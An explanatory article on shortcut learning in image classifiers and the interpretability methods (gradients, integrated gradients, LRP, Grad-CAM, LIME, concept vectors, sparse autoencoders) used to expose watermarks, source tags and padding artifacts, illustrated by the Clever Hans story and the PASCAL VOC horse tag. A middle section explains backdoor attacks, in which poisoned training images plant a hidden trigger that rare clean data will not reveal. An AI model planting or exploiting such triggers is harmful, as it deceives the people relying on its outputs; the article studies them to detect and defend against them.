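# Shortcut learning revealed by interpretability: background artifacts, watermarks and backdoor triggers

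## What shortcuts and triggers are, and why test accuracy misses them

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. When its owner, the Berlin schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, gave it a sum, it tapped out the answer with a forefoot, usually correctly. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, looked for trickery and found none. *Clever Hans* (1907), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, later explained what the horse was responding to. Machine-learning researchers now use the term "Clever Hans effect" when a model gives right answers for the wrong reason.

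Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. When he held up cards with numerals on them, the horse gave the right answer in 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests in which nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, the horse answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which it could still see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which it could not. The horse was responding to the questioners' movements. They leaned forward slightly after asking the question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up by a tiny amount at the right count, which stopped it. Pfungst could turn his back on the horse and still get his answer, although later accounts often place the cue in the questioner's face. Once he knew the signal, he could produce mistakes at will. For example, when he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent over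 until the count reached 14, the horse tapped 14.

The public exhibitions could not have shown whether Clever Hans was doing arithmetic or responding to the questioner's movements. The horse could usually see a questioner who knew the answer, so more exhibitions would only have produced more apparent arithmetic. The two explanations predicted different results only once Pfungst broke the link between the right answer and the questioner's movements.

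### Shortcuts, spurious correlations, artifacts and confounders

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data, and on similar test data, but relies on a cue unrelated to the intended task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated the idea with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way but no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of the intended rule, shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, as did counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

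A shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a cue and a label that holds in the collected data but need not hold elsewhere. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) divide a model's input features into those relevant to the intended task and all the rest. Any correlation between the rest and the label is spurious, however strong it is, and a shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Spurious correlations are therefore a property of the data, so finding a suspicious tag in a dataset does not establish that the model uses it.

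Whether a feature is spurious or relevant depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of classifying photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is a spurious cue if the task is to identify the type of bird but a relevant one if the task is to identify its habitat. This correlation exists in the world, because waterbirds spend more time near water. Other correlations come from how the data were collected, for example if one photographer signed all the waterbird pictures and nobody signed the landbird pictures. An artifact is a feature introduced by collecting or processing the data, such as a watermark, hospital tag, border or scanner mark. One much-discussed classifier used a copyright tag to recognise horses.

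"Confounder" is the term most likely to mislead. In the study of cause and effect, it means a common cause. Suppose chest X-rays come from several hospitals, each of which places its own metal token on the film. The hospital determines which token appears, and its mix of patients affects how often the label is "pneumonia". The hospital is therefore the confounder, and a model can use the token as a cue. Many machine-learning papers call the token itself the confounder, but Steinmann and colleagues advise against this. The loose usage partly reflects how the field grew. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes separate communities that study the same failure under different names (robust optimisation, invariant risk minimisation, shortcut learning, simplicity bias, Clever Hans) and mostly cite their own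 members.

### Why training favours the easy cue

Suppose a training set has 1,000 dog photographs and 1,000 cat photographs, with a watermark on 800 of the dog photographs and 200 of the cat photographs. Each photograph is labelled "dog" or "cat", with no explanation of what makes it one. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error on these examples, so the model can learn any cue that lowers the error, including the watermark. When several cues would work, it tends to learn the easier one, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

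Neural networks' preference for simple features can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked two small pictures to make each image, pairing a handwritten 0 with a car for one class and a handwritten 1 with a truck for the other. Either half is enough to classify the image. To find out which half the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled one half at a time among the images. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the vehicles left it intact. In the paper's synthetic data, the networks relied on the simplest feature even when more complex features predicted the label better, so the bias also lowered accuracy on the original data.

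A cue can be easy to learn for reasons other than simplicity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it. In one set of runs, the intended feature matched the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large. The networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would have. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it, and greater depth made it worse. A standard image network also gave too much weight to the larger of two coloured objects, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. This may be why backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, are such common shortcuts.

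In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that a small network can learn an easy cue at the expense of the correct rule. Their inputs are strings of *d* values, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, so neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts it, and the network has to combine them. The third value, x₃, equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. Early in training, the weights on both features grow by a constant factor at each step, but the easy cue gets a head start larger by a factor of roughly √d. Soon the network classifies most examples confidently by x₃ alone. These examples then contribute almost nothing to the error that drives learning, so the weights on the correct combination almost stop growing. As *d* increases, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the cue agrees with the label and to 0 on those where it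 does not.

The theorem applies only when the disagreeing examples are very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log *d*. It does not cover a fixed share, such as the 20% in the watermark collection. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a large enough fixed share, the network learned the correct rule late and kept the easy one, with some neurons carrying the correct feature and others the spurious one. A model can therefore perform well on both groups and still contain the shortcut.

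The amount of training data also affects which cues a network learns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. The description's length is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus the number of examples times the bits needed per example to correct the rule's errors. In the watermark collection, "watermark means dog" takes very few bits to state, but its 20% error rate adds about 0.72 bits per photograph. A rule that uses the animal's looks and never errs saves those bits. With 2,000 photographs, it gives a shorter description only if stating it takes fewer than about 1,440 extra bits; with two million photographs, the limit rises to about 1.44 million. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured, watermarked digits changed features in the order this account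 predicts. More data does not always prevent shortcuts, though. By the same reasoning, a large enough dataset can also favour complicated cues peculiar to the places where the data came from, and a model that uses them may fail somewhere new.

The training procedure can also affect which features a model learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of turning errors into weight updates, with a newer method called Muon on digit images containing a spurious pixel. Gradient descent concentrated on whichever feature was dominant, while Muon learned both at the same time. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit dominated, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial data. It makes it reasonable to expect by default that models will favor easy cues,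 but it cannot show which cue a particular model uses.

### What a test set from the same source measures

Developers usually make a test set by shuffling one collection and holding part of it back, so the test set contains the same watermarks in the same proportions as the training data. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists such splits among the causes of the problem, because they preserve the training data's biases and so hide a model's reliance on them. Delzer and Bender add that the validation data, which developers use to choose between models, often share the bias, so developers can end up favouring the model with the shortcut.

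Let *p* be the share of dog photographs with the watermark and *q* the share of cat photographs with it. With equal numbers of dogs and cats, the rule "watermark means dog" has an accuracy of (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2.

| Test photographs | Dogs with watermark | Cats with watermark | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Watermark balanced across classes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
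| Proportions reversed | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The rule is the same in every row. On the first row, a model that had learned something real about dogs and cats, but was right only 80% of the time, would get the same score as the rule, and more testing on that source would not distinguish the two. Real models usually mix cues, so their scores fall less steeply. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on photographs watermarked in these proportions. On a standard performance measure where guessing gives 0.5, the networks' score dropped from 0.92 on same-source data to 0.79 on balanced data.

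Moving from the first row to either of the others is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. Testing on shifted data can expose a shortcut, as Pfungst's blinders did, but only if the shift breaks the correlation the shortcut depends on, so the test's designer has to suspect the cue already or choose the right shift by luck. For example, photographs from a second city would not expose a model's reliance on the watermark if the same agency had stamped them in the same way.

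### Triggers, or shortcuts planted on purpose

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail, most often by altering an input after training is over. A model that has learned the watermark rule is easy to attack this way, by pasting the watermark onto a photograph of a cat. A backdoor attack starts earlier, when the attacker adds a small number of altered examples to the training data. These might be photographs with a small coloured patch in the corner, all labelled "horse" whatever they show. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary photographs but answers "horse" when the patch is present. This hidden behaviour is the backdoor, and the pattern that activates it, here the patch, is the trigger.

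Researchers report both a backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and its attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. A successful attack leaves accuracy about the same as it would be without the attack, while pushing the attack success rate towards 100%. Only someone who has the trigger can measure the attack success rate.

In Steinmann and colleagues' scheme, a trigger is another irrelevant feature that correlates with a label, in this case because someone deliberately distorted the sampling process. Networks also seem to learn triggers the way they learn other shortcuts. In experiments on small colour images, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) added a simple two-layer side branch to a deeper network and tracked both parts under five different attacks. Early in training, the side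 branch had a higher attack success rate than the deeper network and lower accuracy on ordinary images, which indicates that the trigger was easier to learn than the features of the images themselves.

A trigger differs from a shortcut like the watermark in intent and rarity. Someone plants a trigger deliberately, but that intent may leave no mark in the model. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes "natural backdoors" in models that analyse computer programs. These are tokens so strongly tied to a label in biased but untampered data that they can work like triggers, although nobody planted them. Researchers dispute whether a planted trigger can be told from an ordinary strong feature without assumptions about the attack. As for rarity, half of the photographs in the watermark collection carry the watermark, so anyone who examines a few dozen of the model's decisions will come across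 it. A well-chosen trigger appears in practically no ordinary input, so an investigator who has only clean data has no example of the behaviour to examine.

Research on shortcuts and research on backdoors have been largely separate. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that only a few studies have treated backdoors as spurious correlations, and suggests that defences against one might work against the other. Both problems call for evidence beyond a test score, and the model's own computation is an obvious place to look for it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) provides some evidence that this can help. The researchers trained horse-and-zebra classifiers with a watermark on a growing share of the images, then compared accuracy with attribution maps, which score each part of an input by its contribution to the output.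 When 25% of the images had the watermark, accuracy differed by only 3.6% between clean and watermarked test images, but the watermark ranked between second and third, on average, among the image segments compared. However, the researchers had added the watermark themselves and knew which segment to check, so the experiment doesn't show whether looking inside a model can reveal a cue that accuracy hides to someone who doesn't know what the cue is.

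## How attribution and concept methods work

Whether a method can reveal an unsuspected cue depends partly on what investigators must supply. Some methods need an input that contains the cue, others need a set of examples of the suspected property, and a few need neither.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of computing an attribution map depends on assumptions, for example about what it means for part of an input to be absent. Two methods can therefore disagree about the same prediction without either being wrong.

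Suppose a toy model's "dog" score is f = x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ measures how dog-like the animal looks and x₂ is 1 if the photograph has a watermark and 0 if it doesn't. A watermarked photograph with x₁ = 2 scores 5, and 3 of those points come from the watermark. Nobody can read these contributions off a real network, which combines thousands of pixels through millions of weights, so attribution methods try to recover them indirectly.

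### Input gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the output changes as one part of the input changes and the rest stays fixed. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, and these gradients can be drawn as an image called a saliency map. In the toy model, the gradient is 1 for the animal and 3 for the watermark. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which gives 2 and 3. These add up to the output of 5, but only because the toy model is linear.

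As Samek and Müller (2019) point out in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a gradient explains a change in the prediction, not the prediction itself. This matters when the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Going from x = 0 to x = 1 raises the output from 0 to about 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034. Similarly, a bold watermark might push a network's "dog" score so close to its maximum that fading the watermark slightly would barely change the score. The watermark's gradient would then be close to zero, even though removing the watermark would change the answer.

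The user supplies only an input, but that input should contain the cue. The toy model's gradient for the watermark is 3 even in photographs without one, but in an image network, the gradient at an empty corner measures the effect of slightly brightening a few pixels there, which is very different from adding a watermark.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with flat regions by adding up gradients over a whole path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input x. For images, the baseline is often a black picture. The score for each part of the input is

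IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, a program makes a series of blends of the baseline and the input, computes the gradient at each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the input minus the baseline. The scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends were usually enough to get within 5% of the exact integral, and they recommend using more if the scores don't add up. In the levelling-off example, this method gives x the full 0.993.

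The choice of baseline can determine whether the watermark shows up at all. In the toy model, the gradients are 1 and 3 everywhere, so each score is the gradient times the input's distance from the baseline.

| Photograph (x₁, x₂) | Baseline | Animal's score | Watermark's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), watermarked | (0, 0) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 1), watermarked | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 0), no watermark | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
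| (2, 0), no watermark | (0, 1) | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The top two rows describe the same model and photograph. The baseline (0, 1) represents an animal-free picture with the same watermark, so the watermark explains none of the difference and gets a score of 0. The calculation is correct, but anyone looking only at that map would miss the watermark.

Ordinary baselines can also lower a watermark's score, as the baseline (0, 1) does. If the baseline is the average of all the training photographs, and half of them have the watermark in the same place, the baseline contains a half-strength watermark and the score falls from 3 to 1.5. A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so it would hide a black border or a black tag. Comparing maps from several baselines is an easy precaution.

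In the bottom row, the baseline contains the watermark, so the watermark's absence gets a score of −3. This could explain why a model failed to recognise an unmarked dog. But an investigator would already have to suspect the watermark to choose that baseline.

With a suitable baseline, the method can reveal a cue that nobody specified in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. Most of the phrases the method credited made sense, such as "how many" for a number, but the model also used the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. They found this only because one of the questions they examined was about a basketball player called Charles Oakley.

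### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the layer below that, until it reaches the input. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the general rule as

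Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance already assigned to neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, usually the activation of i times the weight connecting them. Each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. The total relevance is the same at every layer, so the input scores add up to the output, f(x).

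The toy model can be built as a small network in which one hidden neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes 2x₂, and the output is their sum. For the photograph (2, 1), the hidden neurons equal 3 and 2, so the output is 5. Relevance then flows backwards from the output, with 3 going to the first hidden neuron and 2 to the second. Two thirds of the first neuron's value came from the animal and one third from the watermark, so it passes 2 to the animal and 1 to the watermark. The second neuron passes its full 2 to the watermark. The final scores are 2 for the animal and 3 for the watermark.

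LRP has an implicit baseline, even though the user doesn't choose one. Sarpong and Commey note that for a network with standard rectified units and no constant terms, a common version of LRP gives the same result as multiplying gradients by the input. That amounts to a comparison with an all-zero input, so a cue made of zero-valued pixels gets no relevance. The user must choose a rule for each layer. The basic rule becomes unstable when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, because it divides by their sum. One variant adds a small constant to the denominator, and another gives extra weight to positive contributions.

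Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, so part of an LRP map may reflect how the network is built. Samek and Müller, who have both worked on LRP, stress that it needs only one forward and one backward pass and avoids the noisy gradients of deep networks. Its speed makes it practical to compute thousands of heatmaps and cluster them, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

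### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. In a convolutional network, the usual kind of image network at the time, this layer consists of many feature maps. Each is a coarse grid showing where in the image the network found a particular pattern. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight αₖ, the average gradient of the class score y over all Z cells of the grid. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

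αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one feature map responds to fur and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to lettering and has a weight of 1.5. If the cell over the dog has activations of 4 for fur and 0 for lettering, its heatmap value is 2. If the cell over the watermark has activations of 0 for fur and 2 for lettering, its value is 3, so the watermark is the brightest spot.

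Each step loses some information. The grid was only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so a small tag can blur into whatever is next to it. Averaging gives lettering the same weight everywhere in the image, even if the network uses it only in one corner. Setting negative totals to zero hides evidence against a class. For example, if the watermark lowers the "cat" score, it may appear on the heatmap for "dog" but not on the one for "cat".

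A heatmap also shows which region of an image mattered, but not which property of that region. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. Their conclusion that the network had learned a gender stereotype also relied on its errors and its training data. It misclassified female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

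### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to a model's gradients or neurons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain one prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the original in the neighbourhood of that input. For a photograph, LIME:

1. divides the image into patches of similar pixels;
2. makes many copies with random patches greyed out;
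3. runs the original model on every copy;
4. fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches are visible.

The linear model g minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of visible and hidden patches, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The term Ω(g) limits how many patches the explanation can use. In the toy model, there are only four possible copies. With both parts hidden the output is 0, with only the animal visible it is 2, with only the watermark visible it is 3, and with both visible it is 5. The linear model g = 2z₁ + 3z₂ fits all four exactly, and its coefficients are the scores. If the explanation could use only one part, it would name the watermark.

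Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

LIME can find only cues that match its way of dividing the input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding patches can't isolate a tint that covers the whole image. The choice of baseline also matters, because a grey watermark could survive when patches are greyed out. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

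### Concept vectors

Attribution methods score parts of an input, such as regions of an image or words in a text. Concept methods score properties that could appear anywhere in the input, such as "striped" or "watermarked". They rely on the finding that many such properties correspond to directions in a network's activations, which are the values of the neurons in one layer.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts with a property that the investigator suspects the network relies on. The investigator collects images that have the property and comparison images that don't, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at a chosen layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the activations from images with the property.

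The next step is to find out whether the network's answer depends on that direction. For each image of a class, such as "dog", the investigator computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations, then takes its dot product with v. A positive result means that moving the activations slightly in the direction of the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive result:

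TCAV = (number of class images with ∇h(a) · v > 0) / (number of class images)

where a is an image's activations and h computes the class score from them.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, the watermark vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradients for four dog photographs are (1, 1), (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−2, 1). The dot products of the gradients with the watermark vector are 1.4, 0.4, 1.0 and −0.4. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

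The dog photographs don't need to contain the watermark, because the calculation estimates what would happen if the activations moved towards it. The score counts only the signs of the dot products, so if all four had been 0.001, the score would have been 1 despite the tiny effect. Even a meaningless direction gets some score, so a careful user repeats the procedure with random sets of images and checks that the concept's score is clearly different from theirs. If all the watermarked examples were taken outdoors and the comparison images indoors, the vector may represent "outdoors" instead of the watermark.

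Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, raise another difficulty. A direction can represent a property well and still have almost no effect on the output. They therefore search for directions that matter to the prediction. The relevance of a direction u in one image is

R = (u · a) × (u · c)

where a is the image's activations and c describes how strongly the output responds to each of them. Relevance is high only if the property is present and the model responds to it, whereas TCAV considers only the response. One of their methods finds the direction with the highest average relevance over a set of images, so the user needs no labelled examples of a concept. Another divided a network's evidence for "basketball" into parts that looked like the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.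 People still have to look at the results and decide what each part represents.

### Training-example attribution

Attribution can also go back to the training data and ask which examples led the model to its answer. An influence function estimates how the error on a test input would change if one training example counted slightly more. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give the formula as

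I = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

The two gradients describe how the errors on the test input and the training example change with the model's weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the average training error. For a model with one weight, gradients of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 6 give an influence of −1. The negative sign means that counting the training example more heavily during training would reduce the test error.

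H has a row and a column for every weight, so using it in a large network takes a great deal of computation. Influence functions also tend to pick out the same mislabelled or unusual training images for many different test inputs. Bacha and George mainly used a score that takes less computation, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. They then computed how sensitive this score was to each pixel of the training image, which produced a heatmap of the training image instead of the test image.

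Identifying the training images that most influenced a prediction can reveal a cue that is missing from the test input. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. In one of these misclassified pictures, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, but it couldn't reveal the problem because the square was absent. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and their heatmaps highlighted the squares. This method requires the training data, which outside investigators often don't have.

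### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without a list of suspects. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations a as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and then to reconstruct a from them:

s = max(0, Wa + b)

â = Ds + d

Training adjusts W, b, D and d to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ sᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most feature strengths sᵢ to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the activations, like a concept vector, and D usually has many more columns than there are neurons. If one column were the watermark direction (0.6, 0.8), the activations (1.2, 1.6) could be written as that single feature with strength 2.

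The user supplies activations from a large collection of inputs, with no concept labels. Some of those inputs must contain the cue, however, and the dictionary may not include a feature for a very rare cue. The features also have no names, so people usually interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, then use gradients or change the feature's strength to see whether it affects the output.

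| Method | What the user must supply | Choices that can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | An input containing the cue | Whether to multiply by the input |
| Integrated gradients | An input containing the cue | Baseline, number of steps |
| LRP | An input containing the cue | Rule for each layer |
| Grad-CAM | An input containing the cue | Layer, class to explain |
| LIME | An input containing the cue | Patches, fill-in colour, weighting |
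| TCAV | Examples of the suspected concept, and images of the class | Layer, comparison images |
| Influence functions | A test input, with or without the cue, and the training data | Approximation of H |
| Sparse autoencoders | A large unlabelled collection in which the cue sometimes appears | Layer, dictionary size, λ |

### Removing and inserting the cue

A bright spot on a heatmap or a high concept score is a reason to suspect that a model relies on a particular cue. Researchers can confirm this by changing only that cue and running the model again, much as Pfungst did when he put blinders on the horse Clever Hans.

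Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier, trained on a standard collection of photographs in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. LRP heatmaps for some horse pictures were concentrated on the tag, and cutting it out sharply lowered the "horse" score. The same edit barely affected a neural network trained for the same task, whose heatmaps focused on the horse and rider, so the edit had not simply spoiled the pictures. They then pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

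It is worth testing both removal and addition of the watermark, because either test alone can miss the model's reliance on it. If a model answers "dog" when it detects either a dog or a watermark, removing the watermark from a dog photograph does not change the answer, but adding it to a cat photograph does. If the model needs both a dog and a watermark to answer "dog", only the removal changes the answer.

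Heatmaps can't always show whether two parts of an input act jointly or independently. Sarpong and Commey consider the model f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where neither part has any effect without the other. With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients give each part a score of ½. The model f = ½x₁ + ½x₂, whose parts act independently, gets the same scores. Removing x₂ distinguishes the two models, because the output falls to 0 in the first and to ½ in the second.

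Removing something from an image means putting something else in its place, which can make the result misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may fall just because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data. A grey rectangle placed over a watermark, for example, is itself a new object. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the image provides a useful comparison, as does trying several kinds of filling.

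An occlusion map applies the removal test to the whole image by sliding a patch across it and recording the change in output at each position. The user doesn't need to suspect a particular cue beforehand, but a small patch may cover only part of a cue, and the model has to run once for every position. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as a standard for judging Grad-CAM. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would mean they ranked the regions identically. This agreement is weak, though better than the 0.168 for an earlier gradient method.

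Researchers also use removal and insertion to grade heatmaps. In removal, they delete the highest-scoring pixels first and expect the output to fall quickly if the heatmap is right. In insertion, they start from a blurred image, restore the highest-scoring pixels first, and expect the output to rise quickly. The results depend on the blur or on what replaces the deleted pixels, just as integrated gradients depend on the baseline. Samek and Müller add that this can't be the only measure of quality, because a method could be designed to do well on it. Occlusion is already close to such a method, since it computes its scores by removing parts of the image.

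A stricter version, remove-and-retrain, deletes the highest-scoring pixels from the whole dataset and trains a new model on what is left. The new model is therefore familiar with altered images, and Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests. However, it can wrongly count against a heatmap that identifies a shortcut. If the original model relied on a watermark and researchers delete it from every photograph, the new model may learn to recognise the animals and do just as well, which would suggest that the watermark had not mattered.

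## Audits of image models that nobody had tampered with

In an audit, investigators take a model trained in the ordinary way and look for cues it should not be using. Any artifact they find got into the data by accident, so it is direct evidence that such accidents happen. But nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts the model learned, so they cannot tell how many they missed.

### The horse tag in PASCAL VOC

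The tagged horse pictures that Lapuschkin and colleagues edited come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had long used to compare image classifiers. The tagged pictures all came from one online repository of horse photographs, and nobody noticed the tags for almost a decade. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that people checking the collection looked only at the horses. The example was challenged in 2026.

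The test scores gave no reason to look more closely. The researchers measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks the pictures that contain a horse above those that don't. The older Fisher vector model scored 80.5% on horses, close to the neural network's 81.6%. Across all 20 classes the gap was much wider (60.0% against 72.1%), so horses looked like one of the older model's strengths.

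The Fisher vector model also appeared to do well on boats, at 70.9%, but it relied on water. Its heatmaps gave high scores to the water at the bottom of the picture and negative scores to boats that blocked it. When the researchers tried a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the model classified it as "aeroplane". The neural network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for "boat".

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models differed. The Fisher vector model describes parts of the picture separately (the whole, three strips and four quarters), which makes it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same corner. The neural network had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses, before the researchers adapted it to PASCAL VOC. The two models also learned from different editions of PASCAL VOC, one from 2007 and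 the other from 2012. The comparison therefore can't show whether the network ignored the tag because of its design or its training data.

### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

The researchers first found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is too slow for a whole dataset. They then developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person has to examine only a few examples from each group. For one class at a time, the procedure is:

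1. compute an LRP heatmap for every picture;
2. shrink all the heatmaps to the same size, here a grid of 20 by 20 cells;
3. link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most, which gives a similarity graph;
4. use the graph's eigenvalues to estimate how many separate groups it contains;
5. sort the heatmaps into that many clusters and have a person inspect them.

The eigenvalues come from a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. Each entry of W is the strength of the link between two heatmaps, and the diagonal matrix D holds each heatmap's total link strength. For example, four heatmaps might form two pairs, one focused on the horse and the other on the tag, with a link of strength 1 within each pair and no links between pairs. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 2 and 2. The number of zeros equals the number of completely separate groups, here two. If a weak link of strength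 0.1 joins one pair to the other, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now zero, but the jump after the second still indicates two groups. Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups, so investigators look for this jump, called the eigengap.

For the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. The researchers identified four strategies in the clusters:

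- a horse and rider;
- the source tag in portrait-format pictures;
- hurdles and other scenery from riding events;
- the source tag in landscape-format pictures.

The tag probably formed two clusters because shrinking pictures of different shapes to the same square puts it in different parts of the grid. Clustering the photographs themselves produced only one main group, as did clustering the neural network's heatmaps. The tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominated the Fisher vector model's heatmaps.

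The researchers already knew about the horse tag before they used SpRAy, but the method would have led them to the horse class. When they ranked the 20 classes by how clearly the Fisher vector heatmaps split into groups, horses came first and boats second.

The heatmaps indicated that only the Fisher vector model used hurdles as a cue for horses, although both models recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles. Such pictures tend to show a horse head-on in mid-jump, and the neural network's heatmaps concentrated on the horse and the rider's knees. Comparing accuracy with and without a cue can mislead when something else in the picture tends to appear with it, which is why the researchers needed heatmaps as well as test results.

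### The padding around aeroplanes

SpRAy did reveal an unknown shortcut in the neural network, which had ignored the horse tag. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had shrunk each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels along its edge. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this padding usually creates smooth blue bands at the top and bottom. One small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps had high relevance in those bands. The researchers had previously inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

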